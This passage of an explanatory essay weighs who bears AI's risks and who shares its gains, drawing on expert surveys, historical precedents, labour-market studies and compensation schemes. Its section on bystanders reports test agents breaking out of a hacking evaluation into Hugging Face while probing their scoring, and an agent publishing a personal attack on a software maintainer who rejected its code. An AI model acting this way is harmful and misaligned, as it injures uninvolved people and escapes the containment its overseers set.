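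The experts ranked "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" among the five most severe risks, with a mean score of 3.47 out of 5; the highest score for any risk was 3.49. They estimated an 18 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before, and an 11 per cent chance with practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. When the experts chose their three greatest worries from the whole list, 23.5 per cent included this risk and 21.6 per cent included dangerous AI capabilities.

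They also found that those most exposed to AI risks have the least responsibility for dealing with them. The experts typically rated the public and users of AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues note that the same is true of aviation and medicines, where mandatory standards and legal liability push the responsible parties to protect everyone else. They consider such mechanisms new or missing for AI. They asked the experts about severity, vulnerability and responsibility, but not about whether the people at risk had agreed to it or should have a veto.

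The panel was very uneven by region. Of the experts whose region is recorded, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia, 15 from Oceania, 6 from the Middle East, 3 from Latin America and the Caribbean, 2 from Africa and 1 from elsewhere. Africa accounted for less than 1 per cent of these experts, far below its share of the world's population.

This is a reason for caution about the results, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The regional figures add up to only 211, so the regions of the other 61 experts are unknown. North Americans and Europeans made up 79 per cent of those with a known region, and their share of the full panel could be from 61 to 84 per cent. The organisers recruited from their own database, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and volunteers, so the panel partly reflects whom they knew, who wanted to take part and where specialists in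 AI risk work. An expert's region is a weak guide to her values, and two more experts from Nairobi would not have represented Africa as elected delegates might.

The imbalance matters more for some judgements than for others. An engineer's estimate of whether a model can help build a weapon should not depend much on where she lives. But people in poor countries may have different views on how bad it would be for a country to miss the benefits of AI, or how much danger is worth accepting to get them.

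The International AI Safety Report draws on a wider range of countries. More than 30 governments and international organisations, including the governments of Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, nominated members of its advisory panel. But nearly all its writers work for European or North American institutions, and the panel gave only technical feedback, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The writers also make no policy recommendations, so they do not say what level of risk is acceptable or who should set it. Their own figures on AI use show the need for wider involvement. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. People who don't use AI get few of its direct benefits, but a catastrophe would still affect them.

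Countries take part as unequally in governing AI as in assessing it. Chesterman cites a United Nations review, for which he was principal researcher, of some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven wealthy countries of the G7 were party to all of them, and more than a hundred states were party to none. He thinks the division between public and private power may matter even more. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University researchers counted in 2022. A government could therefore join every international agreement and still have little control over what companies build.

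By 2026, authors who disagreed about much else accepted that people exposed to the risk should share in the gains, but they had done much less to work out what share would be fair. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, but it does not determine what someone is owed for a risk to her life. Häggström and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence called for public approval without giving a procedure for obtaining it.

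Few authors have considered people who want neither the risk nor the gains. Jeb, the Amish farmer who lost an arm to a falling aeroplane part, never wanted to fly, but he could at least use the compensation. If superintelligence succeeds, its makers could offer him a very long life in a society run largely by machines, which he might regard as a further injury.

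## Who has borne the costs of fast technological change

Critics of rapid development often claim that it harms people who neither chose it nor gained from it. These two conditions do not always occur together, since people may benefit from a change that nobody asked them about, or agree to work that leaves them worse off. A loss is also much less serious if a worker recovers from it in two years than if only her grandchildren do.

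### British industrialisation

The economic historian Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the decades in which British workers gained little from industrialisation. He named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the slums of Manchester in 1845. In a 2009 paper, Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Profits took a growing share of national income. Between 1840 and 1900, by contrast, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

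On these figures, a worker who was 20 in 1800 would have been 60 before wages began to catch up, and many workers didn't live that long. Life expectancy at birth in Manchester around 1840 was roughly 25 years, compared with about 41 in England and Wales. Most of the gains therefore went to the children and grandchildren of the people who had endured the factories. Some trades did much worse than average. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half as power looms spread, while everyone who bought cloth benefited from lower prices.

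Hardly any of these workers had a say. Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824 and made breaking machines a capital crime in 1812. Even after the electoral reform of 1832, about four in five men and all women could not vote in parliamentary elections.

Historians dispute how long the pause lasted. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that the real wages of manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. But in 1998 Charles Feinstein used new price data, allowed for unemployment, and found that working-class families' living standards improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen relied on Feinstein's wage figures. In 2005 Gregory Clark used builders' wages and different prices, and found faster growth. If Lindert, Williamson and Clark are right, the pause ended around 1820.

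The other dispute is about what would have happened without the factories. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and in earlier centuries growth like that had pushed wages down. Britain was also at war with France for much of the period until 1815. If wages would otherwise have fallen, even the first generation of industrial workers gained from the new machines, though much less than their employers did.

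### The trade shock from China

Chinese competition with American factories after 1990 was a trade shock, but it probably provides the best modern measure of how long workers and regions take to recover from a sudden economic change. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some made furniture, toys or other goods that China began to export in large quantities, while others faced little Chinese competition. To rule out changes in American demand as the cause, they used China's exports to other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States. In their 2013 paper, they attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment to Chinese competition.

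"On the Persistence of the China Shock" (2021) found that employment rates and incomes in U.S. regions exposed to competition from Chinese imports were still depressed in 2019, even though the shock had stopped growing around 2010.

In 2025 Autor and his colleagues followed individual workers as well as regions. The number of jobs in the exposed regions had recovered after 2010, but most of the new jobs went to people who had been too young to work when the shock began. Many of these were in low-paid services such as retail and hospitality. Few of the original factory workers had moved away to find better work. Regional statistics can therefore show a recovery even if the people who lost their jobs never recover.

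Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimate that Chinese competition lowered prices enough to benefit American consumers by roughly $400,000 for every job it displaced. The change therefore easily passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers. In practice, the losers received very little compensation. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government transfers by $58 per person in the affected region. Only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

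Unlike the handloom weavers, these workers could vote, and their representatives in Congress approved permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000. The vote may have made the policy legitimate, but it didn't give the workers harmed by it a fair share of the gains. They benefited from cheaper goods, but this was small compensation for losing a career.

### Nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands

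The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, between 1946 and 1958. In February 1946 the American military governor asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily "for the good of mankind". Their leader agreed, but the US government had already chosen the site, and nobody offered the islanders a real chance to refuse. Their agreement counts for very little as informed consent, since they could not have understood what the tests would do to their home.

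The US Navy took the people of Bikini Atoll to another atoll with too little food, where they nearly starved, and in 1948 moved them to the small island of Kili. Some families went home around 1970 but had to leave again in 1978 because doctors found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies.

The largest US nuclear test, Castle Bravo in March 1954, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, and the Americans took two days to evacuate the people there. Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations that year to stop the tests, which continued for another four years.

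Compensation for the United States' nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands came late and was incomplete. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided a $150 million trust fund, and a Marshallese tribunal decided the claims. The tribunal awarded more than $2 billion, far more than the fund could pay. In 2001 it awarded the people of Bikini $563 million, of which they received about $2.3 million, or 0.4 per cent. The United States also financed separate trust funds for resettlement, and in 2024 Congress approved a further $700 million for the Marshall Islands, partly to address the tests' legacy.

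Defenders of the tests can argue that nuclear deterrence benefited the islanders too, by preventing another world war. But everyone else received that benefit without losing their homes. Of the three historical cases, this one best fits the critics' claim, because many Bikinians and their descendants still live in exile, whereas British workers' descendants eventually became much richer and American factory workers could buy cheaper goods.

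### Young workers

Concern about AI and employment centres on people starting their careers, because language models are good at the drafting, basic analysis and simple programming that employers give to beginners. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records from the company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could perform or help with, and divided them into five groups.

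Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

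Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than from dismissals or resignations. They also found that employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves.

These findings don't establish that AI caused what happened, because occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in a sample of firms with records going back to 2018.

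| What the comparison adjusts for | Change in young workers' employment, most exposed relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

With all three adjustments, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the data are consistent both with no effect and with one as large as the unadjusted figure. Adjusting for education may also remove some of the effect of AI itself, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university.

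Government records give some support to the finding. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state.

#### The remote-work explanation

The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures.

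Lambert and Schindler found that AI and remote work, examined separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers in heavily exposed occupations. When they examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found less junior hiring at firms that had offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022.

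The timing also fits this explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released.

However, remote work doesn't explain away the Stanford result. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accounted for it using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap narrowed only from 18 to 15 points. Brynjolfsson's team counted young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires. Their data also end in 2025, and the gap in the American payroll data has since grown. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out large effects of AI on employment.

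Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other as causes of the decline in junior hiring. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the pandemic split up junior jobs and turned routine office tasks into material that a machine can read. If so, remote work might have started the decline and AI might now be prolonging it.

#### Graduate unemployment

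Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the official American household survey. They chose June, July and August 2026 because graduates enter the labour market in summer and AI was by then common at work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

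This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. It conflicts less with the payroll study than it seems to. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, Fairlie and Wu would not count her as unemployed, but the payroll data would include one fewer programmer. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only about 2 per cent, so growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Many young people may have been harmed by ending up in worse jobs, which an unemployment rate does not measure.

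The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers both with and without degrees. Since graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, this suggests that something other than AI weakened the whole market for young workers. AI could still have had a smaller effect in particular occupations.

#### Other countries and employers' plans

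Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite a German study in which the link between AI exposure and youth employment was negative but not statistically significant after adjusting for remote work and the recession. Another study, covering 110 economies, found that online job advertisements fell in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

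Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers over the next two years, but significantly more for beginners. In an experiment within the survey, half the managers considered extra work made up of standardised tasks, and the other half considered extra work that required judgement. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new recruit. If employers act on these answers, they will automate the simple tasks through which beginners used to learn, and may later struggle to recruit the experienced people they still want.

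Even if AI caused the whole 19 per cent gap, it is unclear that anyone needed young workers' consent. A baker who opens a better shop does not need permission from the baker across the street, and applicants have no right to a particular vacancy. The stronger complaint is about distribution. A society that gains from AI can afford to help people who start their careers at the wrong moment, but the experience of American factory workers suggests that it won't necessarily do so.

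### Neighbours of data centres

Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects their use to more than double by 2030, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). AI accounts for only part of this use, because data centres also store files and stream films. The local share of electricity matters more to people living nearby than the global share. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, and projects that already have contracts could raise it to 31 per cent by 2034.

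The clearest harm to bystanders so far is a delay in building homes. From 2022, some housing developers in West London heard that they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. Grid capacity had gone to whoever applied first, and a cluster of data centres had taken much of it. Marciniak notes that population growth and the switch from gas to electricity also contributed.

The effect of data centres on household electricity bills is mostly a forecast. A 2024 study for the legislature of Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, found that they were paying the full cost of their service under existing rates. But the new power stations and lines they will need could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. Families that never use AI would pay the increase too, and it would be hardest on poor families.

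In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had several polluting industries. The company ran gas turbines there without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. In spring 2025 an environmental law group counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, and that July the county gave the company a permit for 15. Tests for the city had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but critics objected that the tests left out ozone, the main component of smog. The turbines emit gases that form smog, but their effect on residents' health is still disputed.

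#### The dispute in Cerrillos

A conflict over water in Chile shows what neighbours can achieve when the law lets them object. In 2020 Google obtained environmental approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. The plan allowed it to draw as much as 169 litres of groundwater a second for cooling, in a region that had been in drought for about a decade. Residents formed a campaign group to protect the water supply and challenged the project.

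In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the approval. Marciniak recounts that the court required the assessment to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer beneath central Santiago. Google withdrew its design and announced that a new proposal would use air cooling.

The residents did not have a veto, and the court never asked whether they consented, but they could make the company justify its use of their water before it built anything. This produced a safer design, which is better for them than payment for a dry well. Air cooling usually needs more electricity, so some of the burden may move from the aquifer to the power grid. The process took four years, roughly the time between the release of ChatGPT and the present. Courts can work at that pace when deciding where to put a building, but they would struggle to keep up with new AI models.

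A data centre's neighbours bear most of its local burdens but get only a small part of the benefit, because most people who use Google's services live elsewhere. Hansson's criterion requires a system of risk-taking to benefit each person exposed. Under that criterion, a developer would owe the neighbours something more, such as lower bills or investment in the local water supply.

### Rich and poor countries

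At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, but use is much lower in poor countries. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months. More than 2 billion people had no internet access.

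Profits are even more concentrated than use. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2024, and most of the largest developers are American or Chinese. Elsewhere, governments and businesses generally rent the models and the computers that run them, on terms the owners set. Freely downloadable models reduce this dependence somewhat, but running them on a large scale still requires expensive chips.

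Going without a benefit is different from being harmed. A farmer who has never used a chatbot is no worse off than before, except for any danger AI poses to everyone. Workers in rich countries may even be hurt first. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 per cent in low-income countries. Poor countries that export call-centre and office work would be harmed if AI took it over, because they have less money to support people who lose their jobs. So far, these job losses are mainly a projection.

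### Data workers

Unlike the other groups, people who label text and images for AI companies agreed to the work. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers had labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect it. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, though Sama said that this also had to cover its other costs.

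Workers told the magazine that they read between 150 and 250 passages, some of them describing child abuse, in a nine-hour shift, and four said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama said the target was 70 passages and that counselling was available, but the workers said they had too little of it.

These wages were close to the local minimum for a receptionist, about $1.52 an hour, and some of the workers may have had no better offer. That makes their agreement understandable but doesn't make the exchange fair, especially if they learned how disturbing the material was only after they started. Some other data workers now earn much more. In 2025 the American company Mercor said it paid an average of more than $85 an hour to the doctors, lawyers and other specialists who help train models. The difference partly reflects scarce skills, but also how easily a company can replace a worker who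 complains.

### Bystanders to AI agents

In 2026, some people and organisations were harmed by AI agents they had not agreed to deal with. These agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face had to deal with a real intrusion, even though the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

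In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free charting software Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an article attacking his character and motives. An anonymous person had started the agent and left it largely unsupervised.

These harms were small compared with losing a home or a career, but they closely fit the critics' claim. Hugging Face makes money from AI, so it benefits from the industry, but it gained nothing from being the target of this test. Shambaugh was volunteering his time.

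The usual objection to requiring consent, that it is impossible to ask everyone affected, also has little force here. A company can't ask 8 billion people about superintelligence, but it can ask a computer system's owner before testing whether its agents can break in, as professional security testers routinely do. OpenAI's failure was in containment, since it did not intend its agents to leave the test. In Steigleder's terms, it lacked the control over the danger that makes careful driving permissible. A system's owner can't usefully consent to an accident nobody expects, so the developer owes her secure containment beforehand and compensation if it fails.

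### The gains so far

AI has also brought large gains, some of them to people with little money or power. In an experiment that Marciniak describes, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and those with access to ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time and produced work that evaluators rated 18 per cent better. The participants who wrote worst at first gained most. Among 5,172 customer-support workers at one company, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent, and the less experienced and less skilled workers improved most.

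The same technology seems to help beginners who have a job, but the evidence on young workers suggests it may also reduce the number who get one. If each beginner solves more problems, a firm may need fewer of them. Neither experiment measured wages or hiring across the economy. The loss is easier to see among freelancers. Marciniak reports that those in occupations highly exposed to text and image generators lost both work and earnings after those systems appeared, and that a strong record did not protect them. Their former clients gained from the cheaper substitute.

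The medical evidence is encouraging, but some of it comes from specialised systems rather than the general models that people fear. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. In Kenya, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied almost 40,000 patient visits and found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. But patients did not report significantly better outcomes, and OpenAI was helping to evaluate its own product.

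Refugees are among the people with the least choice about where they live and work. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) covered 2,000 people. In the comparison group, 40.2 per cent held a single job for at least 183 days. Assignment to the AI matching raised that share by 5.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 9.6). Refugees assigned to the matching also seemed to find their first job about three weeks sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

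Cheap access may be the most widespread gain. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the payroll study, asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. Assuming about 82 million users, they estimated the benefit to American consumers at $97 billion in 2024, far more than AI companies earned from those consumers. Such answers are imprecise, but free and cheap services clearly give many people something they value. Young people use these services more than most, so some of those who lose a first job to AI are also among its keenest users.

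### Which costs the evidence establishes

The evidence is much stronger for some of these costs than for others.

| Who bears the cost | Shown | Projected | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | A 19% employment gap in exposed American jobs | Further cuts in hiring, as German managers expect | How much of the gap AI caused |
| Freelancers | Lost work and earnings in exposed occupations | Losses in more kinds of creative work | Whether the losses will last |
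| Neighbours of data centres | Long waits for grid connections in West London | $14 to $37 a month on Virginian bills | Health effects in Memphis |
| People in poor countries | Less access to AI and little ownership of it | Loss of the office work that they export | Whether they will catch up as prices fall |
| Data workers | Low pay for distressing work in Kenya | Less demand for routine labelling | The workload and the quality of support |
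| Bystanders to AI agents | An intrusion at Hugging Face and a published attack on a volunteer | More serious accidents as agents improve | Who should pay for the damage |

The critics' claim is therefore most accurate where the known harm is still fairly small. Bystanders to AI agents had no choice and gained almost nothing, and the neighbours of some data centres are in nearly the same position. Data workers had a choice, though often a poor one. Young workers may be harmed the most, but they also share in the gains, and nobody yet knows how much of their difficulty is due to AI. Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, it is too early to expect a clear answer. The damage to American factory towns took more than a decade to measure properly, and by then many of the workers were too old to start again.

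## Whether the gains can be shared with those who bear the risk

American consumers gained far more from Chinese imports than factory workers lost, yet the workers received almost no compensation. The same could happen with AI, and even a generous payment might not make up for a harm that people never agreed to bear.

### When everyone could gain

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) examines when labour-saving technology can leave everyone better off. It begins with an imaginary market in which people buy insurance before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. Everyone would insure against an invention that made their skills worthless, so if one appeared, the inventors would owe the workers compensation. Redistribution therefore stands in for insurance that people would have bought if they could.

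Nobody sells workers insurance against losses from AI. Workers would have had to buy it before anyone thought of AI, because the premium rises as soon as the danger looks real, but it is hard to write a contract about something not yet invented. Inventors also know more than workers about how close an invention is, and would have little reason to work if they had to hand over everything they earned. The argument that workers would have bought such insurance relies on hypothetical consent. It supports paying them, but it doesn't show that they accepted the risk.

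Without such insurance, everyone can gain if markets work well and transfers waste little, because there is more to divide. If transfers waste a lot, it may be impossible to restore the losers' incomes, and the losers then have good reason to oppose the technology. If markets work badly, the technology can even make everyone poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression, in which better farming methods lowered crop prices, farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what city workers made.

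In the simplest model that Korinek and Stiglitz use, machines do exactly the same work as people. Output is *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is other capital, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. If *F* is the square root of *K* × (*H* + *M*), then 100 units each of capital and human labour produce an output of 100, and workers and capital owners receive 50 each. Adding 21 units of machine labour raises output to 110, but workers' income falls to about 45.5. The owners of the machines receive 9.5, and the owners of the other capital receive 55, although they have done nothing new. These capital owners could repay the workers' whole loss and still be better off than before. A tax on their windfall need not discourage investment, provided the government can tell old capital from new.

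The owners may still refuse to pay. Each innovator has only a small effect on inequality, so he has little reason to give up his own profits, even if innovators as a group need public support. Many instead spend money on lobbying and avoiding tax. Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that workers would believe innovators who promised to help them after becoming rich enough, since the innovators could always say they were not rich enough yet. Factory owners eventually had a reason to support public schooling because they needed skilled workers, but owners of sufficiently capable machines would not have that need.

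### Growth and falling prices

Some economists reply that competition spreads the gains without any scheme. The best evidence is William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while consumers received most of the rest. AI prices have also fallen quickly. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Marciniak adds that smaller and freely downloadable models help new companies compete.

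This is strong evidence about ordinary technologies, but Nordhaus studied a period when most adults had wages to spend. Lower prices mainly help people who have money. If a worker's wage halves while the price of two-fifths of what she buys falls by 90 per cent, her old purchases cost 64 per cent of what they did. Her halved wage still buys about 22 per cent less than her old one did. She is also likely to spend much of her income on housing, which AI can't easily make cheap where land is scarce.

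Wages might not fall permanently. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if investors add other capital as fast as machine labour grows, wages can stay where they were. Workers would then lose nothing in absolute terms, but nearly all the growth would go to other people.

### How the main schemes work

| Scheme | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Profits above 0.1% of world output | People or causes in any country, chosen by distributors |
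| Tax on capital or computing | Owners or users | Income, ownership or use | Usually residents of the taxing country |
| Public stake or fund | Companies, which give up shares | Dividends or the sale of shares | Citizens, through payments or public spending |
| Basic income | Taxpayers, or a public fund | Nothing; payment is regular | Every resident |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Developers and their insurers | Harm that the law attributes to the developer | People who were harmed |

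*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. It suggests rates that rise with profits, like those of an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

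In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it owes $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, a company would start paying when its profits passed about $120 billion, a level a few technology companies have already reached. But a company earning $200 billion would owe only about $800 million.

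The clause is cheap to sign while such profits look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning them by 2060 would take on an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected cost would be $13 billion. Companies therefore have less reason to sign as they become more confident of success.

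Liability compensates victims for particular harms. A developer whose AI agents broke into another company's computers could owe that company the cost of repairs, and compulsory insurance would cover that cost if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers could also charge careless developers more, giving them a reason to take more care before anyone was hurt.

Nuclear power shows the limits of relying on liability. American reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant was required to have only ¥120 billion of cover before the 2011 disaster, and has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation with help from the state. Liability also does little for someone who loses her job because a competitor uses AI lawfully, since courts don't normally treat that as an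 injury.

### What each policy does to inequality

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares how taxes, basic income and shared ownership would affect inequality. It defines transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

In one model, output depends on physical capital, including chips and robots, and on the thinking needed to direct it. The formula is *Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)), where *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital, and *G* combines human thinking (*H*) with AI thinking (*AI*). Production needs both capital and thinking, so most of the income eventually goes to whoever supplies the scarcer one.

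In the first two of five scenarios, AI either remains a tool or can take over only some essential tasks, so human thinking stays scarce. Inequality rises for a time and then falls back towards its earlier level. In the third, AI can do every essential task, so thinking becomes abundant and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. In the fourth, AI systems keep their own earnings and build an economy that outgrows the human one. In the fifth, AI systems ignore human property rights and take everything.

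The third scenario would greatly increase inequality because people own very unequal amounts of capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public company shares over 0.9. The table gives the long-run effects of each policy in that scenario.

| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income inequality |
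|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI services, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged |

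Universal basic capital gives each person a share of the country's capital that they cannot sell, so their income rises automatically as capital grows. A basic income falls behind unless the government links it to capital income. A tax on AI services can reduce inequality at first, but it becomes irrelevant as those services become abundant and their share of income shrinks.

In the model, if residents own all the capital and the government pays out the revenue equally, a tax at rate *τ* multiplies the variance of relative incomes by (1 − *τ*)². A 30 per cent tax would therefore roughly halve the variance and reduce the typical gap by 30 per cent.

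Growiec and colleagues claim that a basic income alone leaves inequality unchanged, but this is true only of absolute gaps. If two people have 10 and 90 units and each receives another 50, the gap is still 80, but the richer person goes from having nine times as much as the poorer one to a little over twice as much. They are right that the overall effect depends on who pays, but their model doesn't estimate how far a tax would reduce investment or drive capital abroad.

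They also cite trials in which a basic income improved well-being and had little effect on how much people worked. But no country has made such a scheme permanent, and the trials took place in economies where most people could still find work. In their policy analysis, they assume that humanity avoids an AI takeover, so they leave out the gravest risk people are being asked to bear.

### What companies and governments have committed to

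In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline still to be announced. If the company measures each rise from the previous step, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, for a total of 15 per cent.

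Investors had valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion earlier in the year, so 5 per cent of the company was worth about $50 billion, or roughly $6 for each person in the world. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the company had not yet explained who would benefit or how it would govern the fund. Anthropic had also committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects. Its seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026).

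When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26 per cent of the company. The foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protection against AI's dangers. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, promised one SpaceX share to every child in America but gave no further details. At about $146 a share, this would cost him $10.7 billion.

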